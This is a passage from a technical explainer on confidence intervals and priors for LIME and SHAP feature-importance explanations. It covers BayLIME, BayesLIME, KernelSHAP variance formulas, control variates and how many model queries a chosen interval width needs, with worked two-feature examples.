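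Giving more weight to the prior mean also makes the explanation less sensitive to kernel width, because the prior mean doesn't depend on the kernel. Zhao and colleagues tested this sensitivity by drawing 5,000 random pairs of kernel widths and dividing the distance between the two explanations by the difference in width. They used many perturbations, such as 1,000, to keep sampling noise low. The median ratio was clearly lower with partial or full priors than with LIME, while BayLIME without prior knowledge again did about as well as LIME.

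A later comparison is less favourable to the option without prior knowledge. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, ran BayLIME with its default zero-centred prior on eight tabular datasets. They measured stability by the average cosine similarity between explanations from repeated runs, which is 1 when the importances always keep the same proportions. BayLIME scored between 0.91 and 0.95, while LIME with ordinary linear regression scored 0.98 or more. The gap is puzzling because shrinking all the importances by the same factor doesn't change cosine similarity. BayLIME's surrogate also fitted the black box better on seven of the eight datasets, sometimes by a wide margin, even though both methods used linear surrogates with the same perturbations and weights. The implementations may therefore have differed in more than the prior. Still, neither study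 found that a zero-centred prior makes explanations more stable. A survey of LIME variants, *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), still lists variation between repeated runs among LIME's main problems.

### Does the prior make explanations more accurate?

A stable explanation is only useful if it describes the black box well. Zhao and colleagues used deletion and insertion scores to test how well explanations described image classifiers. The deletion score measures how quickly the predicted probability falls as patches are removed, starting with the most important, and the insertion score measures how quickly it rises as they are added in the same order.

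In tests on 1,000 ImageNet images for each number of perturbations, BayLIME with Grad-CAM as its prior scored better than both LIME and KernelSHAP. The advantage was most useful between about 100 and 400 perturbations and faded as the number grew, as expected from the weighted average. Grad-CAM alone was better only when there were fewer perturbations than patches. The extra computation was negligible, but Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internals, so an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs could not use this prior.

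The second test used two traffic-sign classifiers with backdoors, meaning that an attacker had trained them to misclassify any image containing a small trigger pattern. The correct answer was therefore known, since a good explanation of the misclassification should highlight the trigger. Zhao and colleagues measured overlap as the area shared by the highlighted region and the trigger, divided by the total area the two cover, and averaged it over 500 attacked images. They also measured the distance from the highlighted patches to the trigger, as a fraction of the largest possible distance.

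| Classifier | Measure | NeuralCleanse (prior) | LIME | BayLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Overlap | 0.000 | 0.385 | 0.406 |
| BadNet | Distance | 0.121 | 0.212 | 0.178 |
| TrojanAttack | Overlap | 0.150 | 0.599 | 0.637 |
| TrojanAttack | Distance | 0.011 | 0.072 | 0.049 |

The gains in overlap over LIME are modest, at 5% and 6%. The BadNet result is still notable because the prior missed the trigger completely. NeuralCleanse had found a spot near the trigger, and Zhao and colleagues blurred that spot into a heatmap, which gave the neighbouring patches some prior importance. Evidently, an inaccurate prior can still help if the error is small and the prior is weak enough for the data to correct it.

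### When the prior is wrong

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that with a bad prior, BayLIME could produce explanations that are "consistently and robustly bad". But they argue that nobody can be certain whether a prior is good, because the true behaviour of the black box is unknown. In their view, a prior is evidence like any other, and a user should discard it only for a sound reason. They add that every Bayesian method depends on trustworthy priors, and that obtaining them is a separate engineering problem.

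The reply is reasonable as long as the weight of the prior matches its reliability. In the one-feature example, $\lambda=20$ amounts to 95% confidence that the importance lies within 0.44 of the prior mean. If the errors behave as the model assumes, the estimate with the prior has a lower average squared error than LIME alone when the prior mean is off by less than 0.33, and a higher one when it is off by more.

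Repeated runs would not reveal a wrong prior mean, because using the prior cuts the spread between runs by a sixth whether the mean is right or wrong. The interval doesn't reveal it either, because its width is set by $V_n$, which depends on the perturbations and the two precisions but not on the outputs. Its half-width is $1.96/\sqrt{120}$, about 0.18, even if the prior and the data contradict each other. The nominal 95% interval would cover the true value 97% of the time with a perfect prior mean, 91% with one that is off by 0.4, and 56% with one that is off by 1.

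Estimating $\alpha$ from the data, as in the partial option, does not reliably protect against a bad prior. A bad prior makes the surrogate fit worse, which lowers $\alpha$ and widens the interval, but a lower $\alpha$ also gives the prior more weight. In the example, a prior mean that is off by 3 would raise the prior's weight from 17% to about 23%. Comparing $\mu_0$ with the plain LIME estimate before combining them gives a better warning.

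Zhao and colleagues did not pursue the intervals, and left the use of the posterior's spread to future work.

### Priors on the size of the error

Slack and colleagues tested how a different prior, the one on $\sigma^2$, affects coverage. They varied its two settings, the weight $n_0$ and the squared error $\sigma_0^2$, and kept the prior on the importances centred on zero. The table gives the coverage of BayesLIME's 95% intervals, in percent, for images of the digit 4 from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

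| $\sigma_0^2$ | $n_0=0.00001$ | $0.1$ | $1$ | $10$ | $100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 95.7 | 96.6 | 96.5 | 94.2 | 72.2 |
| 0.1 | 95.7 | 96.6 | 96.9 | 98.2 | 99.0 |
| 1 | 96.4 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 10 | 96.6 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 100 | 96.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The pattern arises because the posterior for $\sigma^2$ averages $\sigma_0^2$ and the observed $s^2$ with weights $n_0$ and $N$. In the left column, $n_0$ is so small that the prior hardly matters. Even with $\sigma_0^2=100$, the prior adds only 0.001 to the total squared error.

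In the top-right corner, the prior is equivalent to a hundred observations with almost no error. If the test used 100 perturbations, as Slack and colleagues' main coverage test did, the prior halves the estimated variance and makes the intervals about 29% narrower. Coverage would then fall to about 83% for intervals that were otherwise calibrated. The measured coverage is lower, at 72.2%, so the normal model probably fails in other ways too. With $n_0=10$, the same calculation predicts 94%, close to the measured 94.2%.

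In the bottom-right corner, the prior is equivalent to a hundred observations with an average squared error of 100. The black box returns probabilities, so with kernel weights of at most 1 the observed $s^2$ cannot exceed 1, and the prior inflates the variance to at least 50. With 100 perturbations and kernel weights of 1, the intervals would extend almost 3 units on either side of the estimate, although the output can only vary between 0 and 1. They contain the target value every time but are too wide to give the user any information.

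Slack and colleagues conclude that calibration is not very sensitive to these settings, though they also note that strong priors worsen it. Only 11 of the 25 combinations give coverage within two percentage points of 95%, and nine give 100%. These results support their advice to keep the prior weak more than their claim that calibration is robust.

### Priors on the outputs

*ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) puts the prior on the black box's outputs instead of on the importances. The prior is a Gaussian process, which gives the outputs for all coalitions a joint normal distribution. The correlation between two outputs is a product of factors below 1, one for each feature on which the coalitions differ, so similar coalitions should have similar outputs. The method learns the factors from the data, so the user doesn't have to guess any importances. Shapley values are weighted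 sums of outputs, so they have a normal posterior in closed form.

Suppose we have queried every coalition of the two-feature model except the full one. With a prior mean of zero, a variance of 1 and a factor of 0.9 for each feature, the Gaussian process predicts $0.9\times(0.4+0.2)=0.54$ for the missing output, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The Shapley value of feature 1 is then 0.37 ± 0.19, a range that includes the exact value of 0.5. Once we query the full coalition and find 0.8, the estimate becomes exactly 0.5 and the interval shrinks to zero. BayesSHAP's interval stays wide in the same situation, because its linear surrogate treats the interaction between the features as noise.

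ShaplEIG also uses the posterior to choose the next coalition to query. In tests on 15 tasks with up to 512 queries, it was almost always at least as accurate as KernelSHAP and the other standard estimators. However, one run with 2,048 queries could take 23 hours.

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) cuts this computation by a factor of 233 to 1,634 with about the same accuracy on average. Part of the saving comes from querying each coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. Shapley values depend only on the difference between the two outputs in each pair. In the two-feature model, the importance of feature 1 is half of $(0.8-0)+(0.4-0.2)$, which is again 0.5. The method therefore uses only the difference for each pair, and for fixed settings of the Gaussian process, the posterior is the same as if it had used both outputs.

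ShapleyOG had a lower average error across 14 tasks than six estimators without such a prior, at every budget from 256 to 8,192 queries. When each query took at least a tenth of a second, it was also the most accurate for a given total computing time. On a few tasks with at most 20 features, estimators without a prior were more accurate, and Rundel and colleagues do not yet know what those tasks have in common. The experiments did not measure the coverage of the intervals.

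## How can SHAP values get confidence intervals without a prior?

The explainer draws its coalitions at random from a known distribution, so ordinary sampling theory can describe the resulting error in the Shapley values and give confidence intervals for them. Unlike the Bayesian intervals, these don't depend on a statistical model of the black box's outputs. They also don't assume that a linear surrogate fits the black box well.

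### Averaging over random feature orders

A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all orders, so we can estimate it by drawing $M$ orders at random and averaging the contributions. This estimate is a sample mean, and its 95% interval is

$$\hat\phi_i\pm1.96\,\frac{\mathrm{SD}_i}{\sqrt M},$$

where $\mathrm{SD}_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$'s contributions across the sampled orders.

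In the two-feature model, feature 1 contributes 0.4 if it joins first and 0.6 if it joins second, so the standard deviation of its contribution is 0.1. Averaging over 100 orders gives a standard error of 0.01 and an interval of about 0.5 ± 0.02. The same orders also give an interval for feature 2. With $d$ features, each order takes $d-1$ queries once the outputs for the empty and full coalitions are known.

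The formula needs a reasonable number of orders. With four, there is a 1 in 8 chance that they all start with the same feature. The interval then has zero width and is at either 0.4 or 0.6, both of which are wrong.

The 95% also applies to one feature at a time, so with 20 features we should expect about one interval to miss its true value. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué et al., 2023) divides the permitted error probability by the number of features and uses the resulting intervals to decide when to stop sampling. For 20 features, this raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 3.02, and the probability that all 20 intervals contain their true values is then at least 95%.

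### Unbiased KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP's importances come from a regression, so their standard errors are harder to find. Covert and Lee made progress by separating the part of the regression that depends on the black box from the part that doesn't. Let $Z$ be a random coalition, written as zeros and ones and drawn with probability proportional to the Shapley kernel, with the empty and full coalitions left out. Define

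$$A=\mathbb E[ZZ^\top],\qquad b=\mathbb E\big[Z\,(v(Z)-v(\text{none}))\big],\qquad \Delta=v(\text{all})-v(\text{none}).$$

The exact Shapley values are then

$$\phi=A^{-1}\left(b-\mathbf 1\,\frac{\mathbf 1^\top A^{-1}b-\Delta}{\mathbf 1^\top A^{-1}\mathbf 1}\right),$$

where the fraction makes the importances add up to $\Delta$.

Each entry of $A$ is the probability that a random coalition contains two given features. The diagonal entries are always 1/2, and the others depend only on the number of features, so we can calculate $A$ without querying the black box. Only $b$ depends on the outputs. The original KernelSHAP nevertheless estimates both from the sampled coalitions. Covert and Lee's alternative, unbiased KernelSHAP, uses the exact $A$ and estimates only $b$:

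$$\bar b=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n z_k\,v(z_k)-\tfrac12\,v(\text{none})\,\mathbf 1.$$

The importances are now a linear function of a sample mean. Their average over repeated runs is therefore exactly the Shapley values, and the central limit theorem makes them approximately normal when $n$ is large. Their covariance matrix is

$$\frac1n\,C\Sigma C^\top,\qquad C=A^{-1}-\frac{A^{-1}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top A^{-1}}{\mathbf 1^\top A^{-1}\mathbf 1},\qquad \Sigma=\mathrm{Cov}\big(Zv(Z)\big).$$

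A user can estimate $\Sigma$ from the queries already made. The square roots of the diagonal entries of the full matrix are the standard errors.

In the two-feature model, a single draw gives feature 1 an importance of 0.8 if it picks coalition {1} and 0.2 if it picks {2}. The mean is 0.5, as it should be, and the standard deviation is 0.3. The formula agrees:

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}0.04&-0.02\\-0.02&0.01\end{pmatrix},\qquad (C\Sigma C^\top)_{11}=0.04+0.01+2(0.02)=0.09.$$

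After 100 draws, the half-width is about 0.059.

The off-diagonal entries matter when a user wants to know which of two features is more important. Here the two importances always add up to 0.8, so an error that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. After 100 draws, the interval for their difference has a half-width of 0.118. Treating the two estimates as independent would give 0.083, which is too small.

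### Why the original version is more precise

The original KernelSHAP has a standard deviation of only 0.1 per draw in the same example, so its interval is a third as wide. (With two features, it gives the same estimate as averaging over orders.)

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that many Shapley estimators have a leading error term of the same form, an average of weighted gaps between the black box's outputs and a surrogate. For the original KernelSHAP, the surrogate is the best linear fit. For unbiased KernelSHAP, the surrogate is zero everywhere, so the whole output contributes to the error, not just the part that the linear fit misses.

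We can check this for feature 1, where coalition {1} has weight 1 and {2} has weight −1. The full outputs, 0.4 and 0.2, become 0.4 and −0.2 after weighting, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The linear fit is 0.1 too high on both coalitions, so the weighted gaps are −0.1 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

The original KernelSHAP is exact for the additive version of the model, where $v(\text{both})=0.6$, but the unbiased version still has a standard deviation of 0.3. Adding 1 to every output leaves the Shapley values unchanged but increases the unbiased version's standard deviation from 0.3 to 1.3. Subtracting the baseline from each output before averaging would prevent this increase.

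Covert and Lee compared the estimators on 100 inputs from each of four datasets, with 100 runs per input. The table shows how many samples each estimator needed to reach a given mean squared error, relative to the best one.

| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
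| Original | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Original, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without pairing, the unbiased version needed at least 24 times as many samples as the original. For the census data, its intervals would be more than five times as wide as the original's with the same number of samples.

The original version's bias was negligible. With 256 samples on the census data, its squared bias was zero to four decimal places, and its variance was 0.0007. The unbiased version had a variance of 0.0208. Its measured squared bias was 0.0002 even though its true bias is zero, so the experiment could not have detected very small biases. Still, there is little reason to accept so much extra variance to remove a bias this small. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from this comparison, noting that attempts to remove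 the bias have generally led to much higher variance.

### Pairing each coalition with its complement

The paired estimators in the table query each sampled coalition together with its complement, as *ShapleyOG* does. In the two-feature model, the single pair {1} and {2} gives the exact Shapley values.

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that the paired version of the original KernelSHAP is exact for any number of features if the black box has no interactions among three or more of them and the sampled coalitions are varied enough to determine the fit. This works because only the difference between a pair's two outputs matters, and in that difference the pairwise interactions reduce to a linear function of the features present, which a linear surrogate can fit perfectly. With no interactions among three or more features, averaging over one random feature order and its reverse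 is also exact. For feature 1, the two orders give 0.4 and 0.6, which average to 0.5.

With more complicated interactions, pairing reduces the error but doesn't remove it. In Covert and Lee's experiments, it cut the number of samples the original KernelSHAP needed by a factor of nine on average. However, their pseudocode counts a pair as one sample. If they counted samples the same way in the experiments, pairing cut the number of black-box queries by about half that factor.

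Pairing helped the unbiased version most on the German credit data, where it reduced the number of samples 41-fold, compared with two- or threefold elsewhere. A large baseline output could explain this, because the baseline's contribution to the error cancels within each pair.

For the same number of queries, pairing can raise the variance of the importances, although Covert and Lee state that it lowers the variance of every importance for any black box. Their proof establishes the reduction for the entries of $b$, but the result doesn't carry over to the importances. Suppose a model with three features returns 0.5 when feature 1 is present and −0.5 when it is absent. Unbiased KernelSHAP then gets the same estimates from each coalition as from its complement, so the second query adds no information. Pairing therefore doubles the variance for the same number of queries.

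The two orders in a pair are not independent, so the standard error calculation has to count each pair as one observation. In the two-feature model, 50 pairs of an order and its reverse all average 0.5, which correctly gives a standard error of zero. Treating them as 100 independent orders would give an interval of ± 0.02, even though the estimate is exact.

The choice between sampling orders and sampling coalitions depends on whether we compare them per draw or per query. In Mayer and Wüthrich's test with ten features, paired orders had a smaller standard deviation per draw than paired coalitions. But a pair of orders took 20 queries and a pair of coalitions took only two. After adjusting for this, KernelSHAP, which samples coalitions, was more efficient.

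### An interval for the original KernelSHAP

Covert and Lee could not derive the original version's variance, because the estimates of $A$ and $b$ come from the same draws and interact. They approximate it by splitting the run into small batches and fitting each batch separately. If the variance is inversely proportional to the number of draws, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\phi_n)\approx\frac mn\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\phi_m),$$

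where $m$ is the batch size and $n$ is the total. For example, 2,000 draws make 20 batches of 100, and the standard error is the standard deviation of the 20 batch estimates divided by $\sqrt{20}$. The method needs no additional queries. Covert and Lee checked the assumption on three datasets and found that the variance multiplied by the number of samples stayed roughly constant.

The method's weakness is its small number of batches. If the batch estimates are normally distributed, 20 batches give the standard error only to within about 16%. The interval should also use the t distribution's multiplier, which is 2.09 for 20 batches.

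Mayer and Wüthrich have since derived the missing formula. They use the constraint on the sum to eliminate the last importance, which leaves a regression on $x$, a vector whose entries are $Z_i-Z_d$ for the other features. If $e$ is the misfit of the best linear surrogate at a random coalition, the remaining importances are approximately normal, with covariance

$$\frac1n\,H^{-1}GH^{-1},\qquad H=\mathbb E[xx^\top],\qquad G=\mathbb E[e^2xx^\top].$$

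In the two-feature model, $x$ is either 1 or −1 and the misfit is −0.1 in both cases, so $H=1$ and $G=0.01$. The standard deviation per draw is again 0.1.

BayesSHAP uses a single $s^2$ for the misfit, whereas $G$ combines each squared misfit with the features of the coalition where it occurs. The formula therefore stays valid even when the surrogate fits some kinds of coalition much worse than others. It also has no prior that pulls the importances together.

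Mayer and Wüthrich tested it on a function with four features, using 1,000 runs at each of five sample sizes. The predicted standard deviations matched the observed ones well, even at the smallest size of 256 draws. This was an easy test, since four features give only 14 coalitions to draw from. They also calculated $G$ and $H$ from all the coalitions, but a user would have to estimate them from the sample.

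### Uncertainty from the reference inputs

So far we have treated $v(S)$ as a single output of the black box. In practice it is usually an average of the outputs obtained by replacing the removed features' values with those from reference inputs, such as past loan applicants. If an explanation uses only 100 past applicants, another 100 would give different importances.

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows that the Shapley value based on many reference inputs is the mean of the Shapley values calculated against each reference separately. We can therefore calculate the importance of income against each of 100 applicants and use the standard error of the mean to build a confidence interval. This works only for the version of SHAP in which removed features take their values from the reference regardless of the features kept.

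If there are too many features to compute Shapley values exactly, we can draw a new feature order and a new reference for each sample. The ordinary standard error then accounts for the variation from both. Merrick and Taly require the estimator to be unbiased for each reference, which is true of random orders but only approximately true of the original KernelSHAP.

Suppose the importance of feature 1 in the two-feature model is 0.3 against half the possible references and 0.7 against the other half, and that the order shifts its contribution by 0.1 up or down. A joint draw gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.22. After 100 joint draws, the interval is 0.5 ± 0.044, more than twice as wide as the interval for the orders alone.

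Reusing references complicates the calculation. If we draw ten references and try ten orders against each, the correct half-width is about 0.125, but treating the 100 results as independent would still give roughly 0.044. If we fix the ten references and sample more and more orders, the usual interval shrinks toward zero width around the average for those ten. That average is the right target if the user wants a comparison with those particular applicants, but not if the applicants are meant to represent a larger population.

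In Merrick and Taly's real example, a model predicted 210 bicycle rentals for a particular hour. With 100 references, the 95% interval ran from −36 to 15 for the hour of day and from −1 to 12 for working day. Both intervals include zero, so they leave unclear whether either feature raised the prediction. With the full test set as references, the intervals shrank to between 0.0 and 5.1 for the hour and between 0.6 and 2.0 for working day. At the time, the official KernelSHAP software issued a warning if a user supplied more than 100 references.

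The hour had a narrow interval around an average importance of only 3, but it had the largest importance of any feature in more than 60% of the comparisons with a single reference. The average was small because positive and negative values largely cancelled out. An interval for the mean doesn't show this, so Merrick and Taly recommend also looking at the distribution of importances across references.

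### Control variates

Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, reduce the sampling error by comparing the black box with a simpler model whose Shapley values are known. They estimate the importances of both models from the same coalitions. If the estimate for the simple model is too high, the estimate for the black box is probably too high as well, and they correct it accordingly:

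$$\tilde\phi=\hat\phi-c\,\big(\hat\phi^{\,\text{simple}}-\phi^{\,\text{simple}}\big),\qquad c=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\phi,\hat\phi^{\,\text{simple}})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi^{\,\text{simple}})}.$$

With the best value of $c$, this multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two estimates. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance and makes the interval 56% narrower.

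The simple model is a Taylor approximation of the black box around the explained input. If the values given to removed features don't depend on the kept features, a linear approximation would give each feature the same contribution in every order, so it would be useless for sampled orders. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore include second-order terms in this case. The method needs the black box's derivatives, or extra queries to approximate them.

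They tested it on five datasets with 40 inputs each, repeating every explanation 50 times. The benefit depended on how smooth the black box was. For KernelSHAP with features removed independently, the typical reduction in variance for the top five features ranged from 3% to 94% for logistic regression. For neural networks, it ranged from a 1% increase to an 86% reduction. For random forests, whose outputs change in steps, the reduction was between 4% and 37%.

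The correction requires estimates of the variance and covariance from a single run. For sampled orders these are simple sample statistics. For KernelSHAP, Goldwasser and Hooker compared three methods, which also offer three ways to calculate an interval:

- The bootstrap draws a new set of coalitions, with replacement, from those already queried and repeats the regression. The spread over many repetitions estimates the variance. They used 200 repetitions, which require no new queries but take some computation.
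- The least-squares method starts from the variance of each coalition's output, which they estimated using ten random replacements for the removed features. It then calculates how this noise affects the regression coefficients.
- The grouped method is Covert and Lee's batch approach. They used 20 groups.

The first two gave nearly identical results, and Goldwasser and Hooker chose least squares because it was faster. However, its formula accounts for noise in the outputs but not for the random choice of coalitions. They argue that the missing part is small because KernelSHAP has little bias, but low bias only means that the estimates are right on average, and they can still vary a lot from one set of coalitions to the next. In the two-feature model, the outputs have no noise, so the least-squares method would give an interval of zero width even though four draws can produce anything from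 0.4 to 0.6. The method probably agreed with the bootstrap in their experiments because the outputs were averaged over only ten replacements, which left enough noise to outweigh the variation between sets of coalitions. The bootstrap is the safer choice when the outputs are exact.

They could not get the grouped method to work reliably. Its variance estimates were erratic, and the "corrected" importances were sometimes more variable than the original ones. With 1,000 coalitions, each group had only 50 to estimate the importances of around 20 features. Larger groups would make each regression more stable but leave fewer groups for estimating the variance. The failure is less damaging for ordinary intervals than for control variates, because an error in the standard error changes only the width of an interval, while an error in $c$ changes the importance itself.

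### Which newer estimators provide intervals?

The bootstrap needs an adjustment if the explainer never draws the same coalition twice. Once the explainer has queried every coalition, the Shapley values are exact, but an ordinary bootstrap would still give a nonzero standard error. Aanes (2026) corrects this in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* by limiting how much the resampled sets can differ from the original. If the explainer has queried 20 of the 40 coalitions of a given size, each resampled set leaves out five of the 20, includes ten once and includes five twice. As the share of queried coalitions approaches 100%, the resampled sets become identical to the original and the standard error falls to zero.

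Aanes compared this method with the bootstrap built into shapr, an R package for Shapley values, which follows Goldwasser and Hooker's approach. Standard deviations across 300 repeated runs served as the true values. With five features and 16 of the 32 coalitions, shapr's estimates of the standard deviations were sometimes slightly too large, while the new method's were slightly too small for some features. With 16 features and 402 of the 65,536 coalitions, the new method was accurate, but shapr's estimates were too small for most features. Aanes reports standard deviations and suggests using more than 300 bootstrap samples for confidence intervals.

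*SIM-Shapley* (2025) refines a KernelSHAP estimate batch by batch. It also produces standard errors and uses them to decide when to stop. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) constructs confidence intervals for a different target, the average size of a feature's SHAP values across a population.

Other recent work focuses on error bounds or average accuracy. *Adalina* (2026) gives a number of queries sufficient to keep the total error below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. For unbiased KernelSHAP, this number grows only slightly faster than the number of features. This guarantee helps in planning a run but doesn't adapt to that run's outputs. Liu and colleagues derive a formula for the mean squared error and use it to choose the surrogate and the coalitions to sample. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and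 Probabilistic Values* compares estimators by their average error over ten runs. Its tree-based version can be several orders of magnitude more accurate than a leading variant of KernelSHAP when the trees approximate the black box well.

Adding intervals to these regression-adjusted methods should be fairly easy. They calculate the surrogate's exact Shapley values and then add an average of weighted gaps between the black box and the surrogate. Fitting the surrogate on one set of queries and measuring the gaps on another makes the added term a sample mean, and its standard error gives an interval, as with random feature orders.

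## How many model queries does a chosen interval width need?

BayesLIME's intervals narrow at a predictable rate, so a user can run a small first batch of queries, called seed perturbations, and calculate from it how many more a chosen width will take. Slack and colleagues call this number perturbations-to-go. SHAP methods have their own stopping rules. Some stop once it is clear which features matter most, which can take far fewer queries than narrowing every interval.

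### From a width to a number of queries

With $N$ perturbations, the posterior variance of an importance is roughly $4s^2/(\bar\pi N)$, where $s^2$ is the error level and $\bar\pi$ the average kernel weight. The 4 comes from the variance of a feature that a coin toss keeps or removes, which is 1/4. The 95% interval therefore extends $1.96\sqrt{4s^2/(\bar\pi N)}$ to each side of the estimate. Setting this distance equal to $W$ and solving for $N$ gives the total number of perturbations, and subtracting the $S$ seeds gives

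$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2}-S.$$

Suppose 200 seed perturbations give $s^2=0.05$ and an average weight of 0.5, and the user chooses $W=0.05$. The total is

$$\frac{4\times0.05}{0.5\times(0.05/1.96)^2}\approx615,$$

so the explainer needs 415 more queries.

Slack and colleagues describe $W$ as the width of the credible interval, but the derivation shows that it is half the width. A user who wants an interval of total width 0.05, such as 0.20 to 0.25, has to set $W=0.025$. This requires 2,459 perturbations in total, four times as many as $W=0.05$, and 2,259 of them are new.

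The port of BayesLIME in time_interpret follows the same convention, with a function that divides the "desired width" by 1.96, as in the formula. For the example, the function returns a total of 615, from which the user still has to subtract the seeds. It uses 1.96 whatever level the user has chosen for the intervals. At 99%, the multiplier should be 2.58 and the total 1,062.

The formula assumes that kernel weights are unrelated to which features a perturbation keeps, but LIME gives more weight to perturbations that keep more features. If each removed feature cuts the weight to a quarter, as in our earlier example, any given feature is present in 80% of the weighted sample instead of 50%. Its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.16, so the formula's constant rises from 4 to 6.25 and the total rises from 615 to 960. BayesSHAP also needs a constant larger than 4, about 5.1 for ten features if the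 explainer draws coalitions in proportion to the Shapley kernel and gives each draw a weight of 1.

The forecast can also be wrong because $s^2$ is estimated from the seeds alone. With normally distributed errors, 200 seeds determine $s^2$ to within about 20%, and the forecast can be off by the same percentage. With very few seeds, the penalty on the importances inflates $s^2$, so the forecast is usually too high. In the two-feature model, 40 seeds would make it three times too high. Recalculating the forecast as the queries come in corrects most of this error and needs no extra queries.

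Slack and colleagues tested the forecast on images from MNIST and ImageNet. They started from a small set of seeds and ran BayesLIME for the number of perturbations the formula gave. The resulting widths were close to those requested. The estimates ranged from 200 to 20,000 perturbations, so a fixed setting such as LIME's default of 5,000 for text would be 25 times the estimate at the low end and a quarter of it at the high end. The test measured only width, and an interval can have the requested width but still miss its target value.

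### Why a narrow kernel needs so many perturbations

The formula has a blind spot when the kernel is narrow. Suppose the surrogate's squared error is $m^2$ everywhere. Since $s^2$ averages the weighted errors, it is about $\bar\pi m^2$, and the average weight cancels:

$$N\approx\frac{4m^2\times1.96^2}{W^2}.$$

A narrow kernel gives most perturbations almost no weight, so a few of them determine the fit. The formula does not account for this and gives no more queries for a narrow kernel than for a wide one, because BayesLIME assumes that the misfit shrinks near the explained input, which would make those few perturbations very informative.

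A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size, $(\sum\pi)^2/\sum\pi^2$, the number of equally weighted perturbations that would be about as informative. If each removed feature cuts a perturbation's weight to a quarter, the effective sample size falls by a factor of 1.36 for every feature in the model. With 20 features the factor is about 470, so 5,000 perturbations are about as informative as 11 equally weighted ones.

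The penalty makes the problem worse by shrinking the differences between importances. In the same example, the average weight is about 0.00008, so the 5,000 perturbations have a combined weight of only 0.41. The identity matrix in LIME's closed-form fit outweighs the data, and the differences come out at about 6% of their proper size. Bringing them to 95% would take about 1.4 million random perturbations, more than the number of coalitions.

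*GLIME* (2023) proves an upper bound on the number of perturbations needed to bring LIME's coefficients close to their target values. The bound grows exponentially with the number of features and very quickly as the kernel narrows. LIME may need fewer perturbations in practice, but it was still unstable in an experiment on an ImageNet picture. With a kernel width of 0.25 and 16,384 perturbations, two runs with different random seeds had an overlap of only 0.38, where 1 would mean identical sets of patches.

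The remedy is to draw perturbations with probability proportional to their kernel weights and then count them all equally. This plain average has the same limit as a weighted average over uniform draws, so the target value stays the same, apart from the effect of the penalty. In our example, this means keeping each feature with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. About 120 perturbations then reduce the loss from the penalty to 5%, compared with 1.4 million before. GLIME-Binomial, which samples this way, had an overlap of 1.00 in the ImageNet example. GLIME-Gauss had an overlap of 0.95, but it perturbs the image with normally distributed noise, which changes the target value.

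### Focused sampling

Slack and colleagues also try to save queries by choosing perturbations that the surrogate is unsure about. Their method, focused sampling, works as follows:

1. Query the seed perturbations and fit the surrogate.
2. Generate a large pool of candidate perturbations without querying them.
3. Calculate the variance of the surrogate's prediction for each candidate, $(1+z^\top Vz)\,s^2$, and draw a batch from the pool, favouring candidates with a high variance.
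4. Query the batch, refit the surrogate, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Only steps 1 and 4 query the black box, so the method is useful when the black box is slow. In Slack and colleagues' test, focused sampling came within an L1 distance of 0.1 of the reference explanation after about 300 queries, a third fewer than the roughly 450 that random sampling needed. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the importances.

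The score ranks candidates only by $z^\top Vz$, because the error level $s^2$ is the same for all of them. This quantity measures how far a candidate's combination of features is from the combinations already covered. The black box's outputs don't affect the ranking, so focused sampling doesn't send more queries to a part of the neighbourhood because the surrogate fits badly there.

Choosing perturbations this way can also change the target value. If the surrogate fits the black box perfectly, every sufficiently varied sample gives the same coefficients. Otherwise, the best linear fit depends on where the perturbations are. Focused sampling leaves the kernel weights unchanged, whereas GLIME-Binomial changes the weights to compensate for its new sampling distribution.

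The two-feature model shows how large the shift can be. With an intercept and a kernel that cuts a coalition's weight to a quarter for each removed feature, LIME's importances are 0.56 and 0.36. If the explainer always queries the coalition with the highest variance, it keeps returning to coalitions with low weights, because querying them does little to reduce the variance. In the long run, 16 of every 25 queries go to the empty coalition and one goes to the full coalition. This exactly cancels the kernel, and the importances become 0.5 and 0.3.

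Drawing the batches at random makes the shift smaller. It also makes the shift fade in long runs, because $z^\top Vz$ shrinks towards zero and the constant 1 in the score then gives every candidate nearly the same chance of being drawn. But users choose focused sampling to keep runs short, so a run may end before the shift fades.

Slack and colleagues' distance measure can test for this bias if the reference explanation comes from random perturbations. A shifted target value would then keep the distance above zero. Since focused sampling reached 0.1, any shift in that test was small, at most about 0.1 summed over all the importances, plus the sampling error of the two explanations. Explanations with a narrower kernel or a worse fit could shift more. A user could remove the bias by multiplying each kernel weight by the ratio of the original sampling probability to the focused one. However,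 very unequal ratios would again make the effective sample small.

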